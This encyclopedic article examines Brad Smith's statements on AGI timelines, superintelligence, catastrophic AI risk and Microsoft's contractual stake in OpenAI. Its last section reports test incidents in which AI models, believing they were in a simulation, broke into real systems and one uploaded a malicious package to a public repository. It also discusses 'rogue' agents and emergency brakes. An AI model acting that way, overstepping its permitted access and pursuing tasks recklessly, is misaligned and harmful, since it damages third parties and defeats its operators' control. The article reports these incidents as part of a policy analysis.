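# Brad Smith on superintelligence, AGI timelines and catastrophic AI risk

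## Who Brad Smith is and what the disputed terms mean

Brad Smith is Vice Chair and President of Microsoft and its leading voice on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). He has spoken publicly about when AI might match or surpass people, what very large-scale harm it could do, and how people could keep control of it. His statements run from November 2023, when he said AI "more powerful than people" was years or decades away, to October 2026, when he called for legally binding global safety rules.

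Smith is a lawyer who was a partner at Covington & Burling before he joined Microsoft in 1993. He became the company's general counsel (its chief lawyer) in 2002 and its president in 2015. His work is mostly with governments, regulators and the press. Microsoft's policy blog published twelve posts under Smith's name between September 2025 and June 2026. Several announce investments, such as $30 billion in the United Kingdom and $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates. Others deal with jobs, training and a British competition inquiry into cloud computing. None of the twelve titles mentions superintelligence or catastrophic risk.

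Smith does not run Microsoft's AI research, so his forecasts are poor evidence of what the company's scientists expect. They are good evidence of what Microsoft is willing to tell ministers and journalists, since the company is held to them later. If he gets a date wrong, the consequences can go beyond the loss of reputation a scientist would suffer, because he may have helped persuade a government to wait or to legislate too early.

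### Microsoft's stake in the answer

Microsoft has a financial interest in the question. It first invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft was left with about 27 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A month later OpenAI's rival Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft therefore profits from the growth of AI even if a competitor of OpenAI builds the better model.

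Microsoft has also been publicly pursuing superintelligence since November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced a "Humanist Superintelligence" team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. An earlier contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing human-level AI of its own. Suleyman promised systems that stay subservient to people and rejected the idea of a race. He also called himself and his colleagues "accelerationists" and said that Microsoft was pursuing, under constraints, recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. He expected the team to need another year or two to produce frontier models, the most capable of their time.

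How much to discount a statement by Smith for self-interest depends on its setting, because Microsoft's interests conflict. If investors believe that human-level AI is close, Microsoft's share of OpenAI and its computing business both gain value, but both may suffer if regulators and customers believe that it is close and dangerous. Smith's reassuring forecast during a crisis at OpenAI protected a Microsoft investment. The legal duties he has called for on AI companies would impose costs on Microsoft too, although a company of its size can afford them more easily than a small competitor can.

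### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. The word "general" distinguishes it from a program that plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best people in nearly every field, so a system could qualify as AGI and still fall well short of superintelligence.

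In practice, writers blur the two terms. Axios used both as broad names for systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across many disciplines. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* for Newsweek, noted that AI developers define superintelligence in several ways. One executive she interviewed, Guy Zidkia of mylo AI, used the stricter sense, in which AI is measured against the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote of something further off, a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans.

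Smith spoke of "this so-called AGI, where computers are more powerful than people" to reporters in Britain on 30 November 2023. Martin Coulter covered the remarks for the news agency Reuters, and in the same article he gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

OpenAI's definition of AGI is demanding, and someone could in principle check whether a system meets it. The system has to work by itself and beat people at most of the tasks that people pay for. Read literally, that includes nursing and plumbing as well as accountancy, and excludes anything that nobody buys. There would still be plenty to argue about, but the disputes would be about evidence, such as which tasks to include, how to count them and which humans to compare with.

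Smith's gloss has none of these conditions. It might refer to intellectual ability, though it is unclear whether he meant peak ability or ability in every area. It might also refer to political power, with machines making decisions instead of people. He may have had this second meaning partly in mind, because in the same remarks he called for "safety brakes" to keep AI under human control. He was talking to reporters, so it would be unfair to expect legal precision, but the vague terms make his forecast vague too, even though he worded it as "absolutely no probability".

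Two imaginary systems show how much the definitions differ. One proves theorems that no mathematician has managed to prove, but it fails at many office jobs. It loses track of a three-week supplier dispute and can't be trusted with the payroll. The other does most paid work slightly better than ordinary staff but never proves anything new.

| Definition | The theorem prover | The office worker |
|---|---|---|
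| AGI, in OpenAI's sense | No. Proving theorems is a tiny part of paid work | Yes, if it works without supervision |
| AGI, in Smith's words of 2023 | Yes if "powerful" means peak ability, no if it means breadth | Probably yes, unless "powerful" means having the upper hand |
| AGI and superintelligence together, as Axios put it | Doubtful. Mathematics is one discipline | Yes |
| Superintelligence in the strict sense | No. It is far too narrow | No. It does not beat the best people |

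Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether the theorem prover meant that Smith's forecast, as he worded it, had failed. OpenAI's wording would leave them much less room to disagree. The theorem prover is also the more awkward case for anyone who thinks of AGI as a single moment, because it is superhuman at some skills and not good enough at others to be hired for them.

In another slip, Coulter opened his article by writing that Smith saw no chance of "super-intelligent" AI within twelve months, when Smith had been talking about AGI. This understated Smith's claim. Anyone who rules out AGI for a year also rules out superintelligence, since a system that far surpasses the best people would also surpass the rest, but someone could rule out superintelligence and still expect AGI.

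### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

The meaning of "superintelligence" broadened much further in the autumn of 2026, when the United States government adopted the word as a name for all AI. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued that evening, describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reproduces the operative clause from the Federal Register. The clause requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and also states that it "will not acknowledge" the older terms wherever the rule applies.

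The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that Executive Order 14434 applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but does not change the wording of statutes, existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump defined “super intelligence” using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law (section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code), which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

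The order's definition of superintelligence covers spam filters and the programs that suggest films on streaming services, so by that definition superintelligence has existed for decades. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey called the immediate change linguistic and warned that organisations would now have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress.

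*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, where he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The reasons for the change had little to do with machines surpassing people. He then held a poll on his social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, also signed the document. Stanciuc lists nobody from Microsoft.

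Official usage changed unevenly. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on 2 October. By 29 October the site had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". In early December Giella still found both terms in use at the State Department and the Department of Energy. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or nearly meet the high standard the word used to imply.

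Lieu's objection matters in practice. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the strict sense is something developers are still trying to build. Under the order's definition, the same ban would cover spam filters.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted the new name. In an interview published on 21 October, he called it "as good a name as anything" and referred further questions to the president (Quasim, 2026, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*). He had already used the word that month in a post on X about containing the AI models that companies run now (Sunil, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*). Nadella thus uses the term for products that customers already have, whereas Suleyman's team is named after something it hopes to build. In the interview, Nadella was commenting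 on the choice of word, not claiming that machines have overtaken people.

Smith said "AI" in the October 2026 remarks that Sunil quotes. Spelling can help interpret other people's statements, since the term is two capitalised words in the order and usually one word in the industry, but journalists and executives do not follow this reliably. For statements made after September 2026, it is safer to look at what the speaker was describing.

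### Three kinds of catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" covers dangers with different causes. Suppose a region loses electricity for two weeks in winter and thousands of people die. One possible cause is misuse, in which attackers used an AI model to find weaknesses in the grid's software and the model did what they asked. Another is an accident, in which an AI system responsible for balancing supply and demand misread a fault and shut down the wrong lines, though nobody intended an outage. A third is loss of control, in which the AI system acted against its operators' wishes and they could not stop it.

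Misuse and accidents can happen without AGI. An attacker needs only a tool that is good at one harmful task, and a mediocre system can cause a serious accident if it is given a critical job. Smith could therefore say in 2023, without contradicting himself, both that AGI was years or decades away and that the time to work on safety was now, provided the safety work was about misuse and accidents. Loss of control depends more on capability, because the system must be able to get around the people trying to halt it. Even so, a system that is good enough at breaking into computers might manage this while being very bad at most other work.

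Until 2026 Smith spoke mostly of misuse and accidents. In November 2023 he asked for brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water and transport. His examples were an elevator, an electrical circuit and a bus, all of which can fail by accident.

By October 2026 Smith was talking about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers or in the world, and the possibility of their going "rogue". Sunil reported that he told the BBC that companies should have to notify the victims when such agents break into their systems, and that AI needs an "emergency brake" to halt harmful activity. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business article, covered the same appeal, including Smith's demand for incident reports. Nadella compared a model inside a company to an employee with access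 to secrets, who may turn out to be an "insider risk".

A rogue agent does something its operators did not want, but they have not fully lost control of it if they can still switch it off, even late. The emergency brake is meant to preserve that ability. Smith's demand for one in 2026 assumes that AI systems will sometimes act against the wishes of the people who run them.

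## When Smith expects AGI, and what he said during the OpenAI crisis

Smith gave his forecast shortly after a boardroom fight at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella heard the news only a few minutes before Altman did. Microsoft had put more than $10 billion into OpenAI and was its largest shareholder, but the board belonged to a non-profit and investors had no seats on it. By 20 November most of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, where Nadella had offered him a new laboratory. OpenAI soon took Altman back.

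Reuters then reported that shortly before the firing, researchers had warned the board of a discovery they thought was dangerous. One source told the agency that an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star") could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Reuters' sources described the warning as one of a longer list of grievances, and also mentioned concerns about selling advances before anyone had assessed the risks.

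Smith told reporters in Britain on 30 November that there was "absolutely no probability" of AGI in the next twelve months, Coulter reported. "It's going to take years, if not many decades", Smith said, but the time to focus on safety was now. When a reporter asked whether a discovery of this kind had contributed to Altman's removal, Smith answered, "I don't think that is the case at all." He acknowledged a "divergence between the board and others" but said that "it wasn't fundamentally about a concern like that".

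The headlines in The Star (*Microsoft president says no chance of super-intelligent AI soon*) and TechCentral both repeated Coulter's mistake of using "super-intelligent" for AGI, and both replaced Smith's twelve months with "soon". Anyone who read only the headline could conclude that Smith had ruled out powerful AI for the foreseeable future, when he had ruled it out only for a year.

Three weeks earlier Smith had offered OpenAI's structure as a reason to trust it. At a conference in Paris on 10 November he asked whether people would rather get their technology from a non-profit or from "a for-profit company that is entirely controlled by one human being", a reference to Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. A week later the non-profit's directors fired Altman, and Microsoft could do nothing to stop them. Smith's argument was already weak before the firing because, as The Economist pointed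 out, OpenAI's board answered only to itself. He was relying on the directors' good intentions, much as Meta's users rely on Zuckerberg's.

### Why the board fired Altman

Smith worded his account of the board's reasons as an opinion, and it was second-hand at best. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had asked the directors for clarity while making plans to hire Altman and his colleagues, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

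Better evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk accused Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, so the people who had removed him had to explain why in court. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also on the board, had come to her with serious concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported her saying that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", and that no single action led to the firing.

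Other witnesses gave similar accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, and Quartz (2026) reported that he had gathered evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quoted Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, complaining of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict did not settle why the board had fired Altman.

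This testimony supports Smith on the main point. Worries that had built up over a year cannot all have come from one discovery that autumn, and these reports of the testimony do not mention Q*. But Reuters never presented Q* as the whole explanation, and a warning from researchers could have added to the directors' distrust without being the main reason for it. The reporter asked Smith only whether the discovery contributed, and the testimony does not justify the "at all" in his answer.

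It also does not show that safety was irrelevant. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified to growing doubts about whether the non-profit was really overseeing OpenAI's commercial arm. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted her as saying that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". If directors cannot believe their chief executive, they also cannot check what that person tells them about safety. Smith was probably right that no single alarming discovery led to Altman's removal. If he meant that the dispute had nothing to do with safety, McCauley's testimony is evidence against that claim.

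### How the forecast has held up

The twelve months Smith spoke of ended on 30 November 2024 without AGI. In October 2025, AI agents were still far from being able to do most economically valuable work. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gave agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects.

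Smith deserves only modest credit for this, because the outcome is nearly as consistent with a good deal of doubt as with his certainty. Someone who had given AGI a 5 per cent chance within the year would have done almost as well. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Smith's forecast of zero scores a perfect 0, and the 5 per cent forecast scores 0.0025.

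The longer forecast is harder to test, because "years, if not many decades" has a lower limit and practically no upper one. If "years" means at least two, only AGI before December 2025 could have proved Smith wrong. That date has passed, so the forecast can no longer fail, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2070. Whether late 2026 looks closer to the short end of his range or the long one depends on how AGI is defined.

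By one reading of Smith's words, computers have already become "more powerful than people", though by broader readings of "powerful" they have not. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate answers to hard questions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A month later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. AI thus passed people in peak ability, at least on these problems, about three years after Smith spoke.

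OpenAI's definition is more demanding. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The best score had risen from one project in forty to two in five within about thirteen months. It was still less than half, and the index is easier to meet than OpenAI's definition in two respects. It covers only work that people can do remotely, and it counts a tie with the professional as a success, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AI to "outperform" humans.

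Fortune (2025) gave a milder version of OpenAI's definition, under which AGI does most "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. This version excludes physical work such as plumbing and requires only that AI match humans, so a model that passed half the projects on the index would have at least an arguable claim to be AGI. However, the 41.3 per cent figure does not measure how much of the progress towards AGI has been made, since the remaining projects may be the hardest. A model that fails at more than half of freelance jobs is plainly not superintelligent in the strict sense.

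Current forecasts still differ by a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier expected a much longer wait, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks it equally likely to come before or after then. Those dates are about seven and seventeen years after Smith's remarks, closer to his "years" than to his "many decades". Smith mentioned the longer wait only as a possibility, but a government that planned around it in 2023 would have planned for a later date than either forecaster now expects.

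### Electricity and the 25-year view

No known public statement by Smith repeats or withdraws the 2023 forecast. Telecomlive's *Microsoft president Brad Smith says* quotes a similar phrase, "years, if not decades", from his November 2025 interview with Fortune in Lisbon (Edwards, 2025, *AI won’t become a bubble*), but he was talking about how long the industry would grow. In June 2026 he said "Nobody knows for sure, but let's not panic", according to Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026). This is much less certain than "absolutely no probability", but he was talking about employment.

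Since 2023 Smith has said much more about how AI will spread than about when it will match people, and he likes to compare it with electricity. He first used the comparison to urge speed. In a January 2025 post, covered in Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’* (2025), he called AI "the electricity of our age" and argued that the next four years could lay the foundation for a quarter century of American economic success. He expected the "fastest first mover" to win the contest with China for international influence.

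Smith later pointed out how slowly electricity had spread. In a February 2026 keynote, he said that 700 million people still lack it after 144 years, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026). He told Il Sole 24 Ore that AI was the next "general purpose technology", economists' term for an invention that spreads through the whole economy, and that electricity had taken decades to reach the global South. In both cases, he was concerned that poorer countries would fall behind. He has also compared today's changes in work with the replacement of horses by cars. GeekWire reported another comparison, from his own career as a lawyer, with the arrival of personal computers, which reduced the need for legal assistants and created jobs in IT.

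In Dublin in October 2026, Smith said AI's effect on the jobs market may take 25 years to play out, according to The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026).

The history of electricity shows how long a working technology can take to spread. Electric lights worked in the 1880s, but building the power stations, laying the cables and finding the money took decades. This does not help predict how long researchers will need to build AGI. Someone could accept everything Smith says about electricity, expect AGI in 2028, and still think the jobs market will be adjusting in 2051. The comparison therefore supports his 25 years but not the "many decades" of 2023.

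Even as a guide to the spread of AI, the comparison with electricity has a weakness. AI reaches many customers through connections they already have, whereas electricity needed new wires. A sufficiently capable AI system could also do part of the work of reorganising a company around it, which a generator could not do for a factory. There are still good reasons to expect delay, because courts, hospitals and banks change their procedures slowly however good the software is, and physical work needs machines that somebody has to build. Smith told Il Sole 24 Ore that a gap between the global North and South had "rapidly emerged" within three years, which implies that adoption has been quick in some places and slow in others. His figure of 25 years could be right for the world as a whole but much too long for, say, an accounting firm in Dublin.

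Slow adoption offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can use a capable model long before most offices do. Smith is patient about jobs, but two days before the Irish Times article he said that industry and governments must "act with urgency" on safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026).

### Microsoft's contract and the meaning of AGI

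Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI reached AGI, which gives critics a specific reason to distrust Smith's 2023 forecast. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the terms back to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened. Smith assured reporters that AGI was far away less than two weeks after the board had shown how suddenly it could act.

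AGI also had a financial definition. The Information reported in December 2024, in an article Willison cites, that under a 2023 agreement AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft nevertheless worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune's account of the October 2025 reorganisation.

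That reorganisation made an independent panel responsible for verifying AGI. Six months later, the companies removed most of what depended on the panel's decision.

| Period | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, with a profit threshold reported from 2023 | Its rights to OpenAI's later technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to checking by an independent expert panel | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and access to research methods; its access to models ran to 2032 in any case |
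| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody, for the purpose of these payments | The revenue share runs to 2030 and the licence to 2032, whatever OpenAI achieves |

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*, the October 2025 terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, OpenAI limited the computing power involved, but to a level far above what leading models then needed. In February 2026 the two companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the procedure for declaring it had not changed. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive.

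In Smith's defence, his remarks to reporters had no effect on the contract, and if the $100 billion threshold already applied, OpenAI had no realistic prospect of meeting it within a year, whatever its researchers discovered. Microsoft therefore did not need him to talk AGI down. He was also right that AGI would not arrive within twelve months. The AGI clause was still in force when Mustafa Suleyman gave a very short timeline in February 2026, so Microsoft was evidently not requiring its executives to call AGI remote.

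The objection is still partly right, but mostly about Smith's certainty. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in a company that had just been through a crisis, and it had every reason to want customers calm. "Very unlikely" would have been defensible in November 2023, but "absolutely no probability" served Microsoft best. Since April 2026, Smith has had much less reason under the contract to defend a long timeline, yet he has not published a shorter one. That is weak evidence that he meant what he said, because an executive may also stay silent to avoid an awkward headline.

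### Suleyman's shorter timeline

Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, expects much faster progress. He moved his chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, onto Microsoft's superintelligence team, according to Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*.

In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within a year or 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer", including work in accounting, law, marketing and project management. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that by June he had retreated from the idea that AI would take over white-collar jobs in that time and spoke instead of automating mundane tasks.

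On 7 December he said AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and "certainly by ’28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, said this allowed slightly more time than the February forecast. The new forecast is also about what models will be able to do, whereas "fully automated" in the earlier one describes what employers will have done, and employers can leave a capable system unused for years.

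Suleyman and Smith therefore disagree less than their dates suggest. If models reach Suleyman's standard in 2028, that will be five years after Smith spoke, which still fits his word "years". Suleyman's standard is also lower than OpenAI's, because it covers only digital work, and perhaps not most of that. The 25 years Smith gives for the jobs market could come after that standard is met. Only the February forecast is hard to reconcile with Smith's view, and Suleyman has since softened it.

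They also argue from different evidence. Smith looks at how long earlier inventions, such as electricity, took to spread. Suleyman looks at computing power, and says that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation are already "baked into the system". Unlike the history of electricity, computing power has some bearing on when AI will match people, though more of it does not guarantee that a model will be able to handle a supplier dispute or a payroll. Suleyman also has an incentive to be optimistic, since he is recruiting for and spending on a project that would make little sense if superintelligence were many decades away.

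Nadella has moved closer to Suleyman's view. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called himself "AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI matters) about AI's possible effects on the economy and politics. Unlike Suleyman, he gave no date in that remark. It should be possible to judge Suleyman's prediction by the end of 2028.

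## Which dangers Smith takes seriously, and which warnings he rejects

Smith's basic claim about the dangers of AI is that, like every technology ever invented, it can become "both a tool and a weapon". He said this in a CNBC interview that aired on 28 August 2023. On this view, the danger lies first in what people do with AI, whether or not they intend harm. Smith also had in mind governments, armies and companies that let AI run critical infrastructure, and he wanted people to be able to "slow things down or turn things off".

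Taylor (2023), in *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*, covered the interview for Fortune and began by saying that humans must stay in control of "superintelligent machines". Smith did not use that phrase in the remarks Taylor quotes. He compared the controls he wanted with circuit breakers and the emergency brake on a school bus, but he spoke only of "A.I.", so the interview is not evidence of what he thinks about superintelligence.

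### From deepfakes to cyberattacks

The harm Smith stresses most has changed. In a May 2023 speech in Washington, he called deepfakes (realistic but false images, video or sound) his biggest concern about AI, Reuters reported. By November he was talking about power grids, water systems and traffic. He told Il Sole 24 Ore that the more important question about military uses was where AI "should not be used".

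By May 2026 Smith put cyberattacks first among the dangers of AI. That month he hosted Rishi Sunak on his podcast, Tools and Weapons. Sunak, who as British prime minister convened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. The two discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company was letting only selected users test it.

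Companies usually ship software as a binary, a file of machine instructions that people cannot easily read. Smith said in Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment* that Mythos could turn a binary back into readable source code and find unfixed bugs. An attacker who learns of such a bug before the software's maker does may be able to break into systems that run the software. Smith said that Mythos, although a general-purpose model, could therefore become "a cyber weapon, so to speak" for hostile states or ransomware gangs.

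Smith acknowledged that security officials had reason to worry first about engineered viruses, and also about nuclear weapons and dirty bombs. But "the real issue is cyberattacks", he said, because far more people attempt those every day than try to make viruses or nuclear weapons. Sunak named North Korea and elements in China and Russia as attackers, and said that AI made it much easier to automate attacks that were already happening on an industrial scale. He was fairly confident that the biggest banks could cope, but more worried about utilities and small financial firms.

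Counting the people who want to do harm helps us guess which danger will arrive first, but it is a poor way to rank dangers by size. In an invented example, AI leads to 10,000 extra cyberattacks a year at $1 million each, and adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The attacks would cost $10 billion a year, while the pandemic's expected cost would be $100 billion a year, even though most decades would pass without one. Smith conceded something like this when he said that one pandemic a century was "more than enough".

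### Human extinction

Smith has neither predicted that AI will cause human extinction nor called it impossible in any of his known public statements. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed it, as did Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. Smith is not among the prominent signatories listed on the Center's page. His absence proves little about his opinion, since an executive who handles relations with governments has other reasons not to sign such a statement.

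The next day, Julia Chatterley told viewers of CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023) that she would ask Smith whether humanity was heading for extinction without regulation. In the interview, Smith said of AI that "we have to keep it under human control" and that safety had to advance "together with innovation", according to The Brand Berries' *We’ve Got To Keep AI “Under Human Control,” Microsoft President Tells CNN*.

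A month later, Smith gave Euronews a fuller answer, calling for safety brakes at "multiple layers" (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). If people did that well, he said, they would recognise that "this is not an existential risk". His reassurance depended on that condition, so it is compatible with a serious risk if people do it badly.

In November 2023, Smith told The Canadian Press that Microsoft did not see AI posing an existential threat "over the next decade", but said "let's solve this problem before the problem arrives". Global News published the interview on 29 November as *AI not an immediate existential threat but 'safety brakes' needed*. The next day, he told reporters in Britain that AGI would take "years, if not many decades". The two forecasts are consistent only if he thought that AGI was more than ten years away, or that people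 could control the first such systems.

In a 2024 interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, Smith said his emergency brake was meant for what people call an existential threat, a "runaway AI that would seek to control or extinguish humanity", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator*. He said that some 50 science fiction films share a plot in which people win by turning the machine off, and concluded that "we better have a way to slow down or turn off AI". He takes the possibility seriously enough to want a safeguard against it, but he has not said how likely he thinks it is.

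*Microsoft’s president says AI needs “human control”*, an article on the Inquirer's technology site, attributes a stronger warning to Smith, that AI could create an extinction risk similar to the effects of nuclear war. The article paraphrases him, and the comparison is closer to the Center's statement than to anything he is on record as saying.

### The warnings about jobs

Smith is much more dismissive of predictions that AI will soon destroy jobs. In June 2026, after students booed mentions of AI at American graduation ceremonies, he published the essay "AI, jobs, and the next generation". He called the booing a "powerful wake-up call for the tech sector" and recalled that people had predicted the end of artists when cameras first appeared.

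He was blunter in an interview about the essay. Axios summarized him as having "slammed tech moguls for hypocritical, grandiose warnings", and Smith used the word "grandiose" himself. He said that AI's effect on work would unfold "over 25 years, not two-and-a-half", and that entrepreneurs find it easier to raise money when investors expect change soon. He also complained of people who had made wrong predictions a decade ago and kept making new ones "with extraordinary conviction". His criticism also applied inside Microsoft, where Suleyman had made his 18-month forecast for office work only four months earlier.

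Two of his complaints went beyond jobs. Anthropic had written that month about the benefits of slowing AI development. Smith's reply to anyone who thought AI was so powerful that it needed a global treaty was to "take your foot off the accelerator yourself". He also warned against proposals for regulation so grandiose that nobody would adopt them. The first complaint accused Anthropic of inconsistency and the second was about politics, but neither denied that the dangers were real. In the remarks Axios published, Smith does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, so it would be wrong to cite them as his verdict on catastrophic risk.

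The essay drew criticism for offering graduates only advice. The Next Web's *Microsoft's president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) noted that Smith had not committed Microsoft to slowing its use of AI, protecting entry-level jobs or paying for large-scale retraining. He had also left out a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States was losing about 16,000 jobs a month to AI. Microsoft was doing something, since Smith had co-written a post in September 2025 about AI training for teachers, students and job seekers. But if the change really will take 25 years, a company has plenty of time to protect the jobs in which people learn their trade, and the essay would have been a natural place for Smith to promise that Microsoft would do so.

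### The test incidents and the appeal of October 2026

In the summer of 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

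On a BBC podcast released on 11 October, Smith again called AI a "tool and a weapon", but also said that it was moving "faster than the speed of safety" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He wanted companies to notify the victims of rogue agents that "break loose". Two days later, on the eve of a summit in Dublin, he told reporters that companies obviously needed to "step up and do more", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

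This differs in tone from Smith's "let's not panic" remark to Axios in June mostly because the subject is different. A month before that interview, he was already complaining to Sunak that no American law required companies to submit frontier models to the government before release, and his advice then was "never go faster than the speed of thought".

In July Smith defended the American government's decision to force two Anthropic models off the market over a cybersecurity risk. "When the government gets that information, I think it's right to act", he told Nolan (2026) in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. His 25-year view of the jobs market did not change in October, The Irish Times reported.

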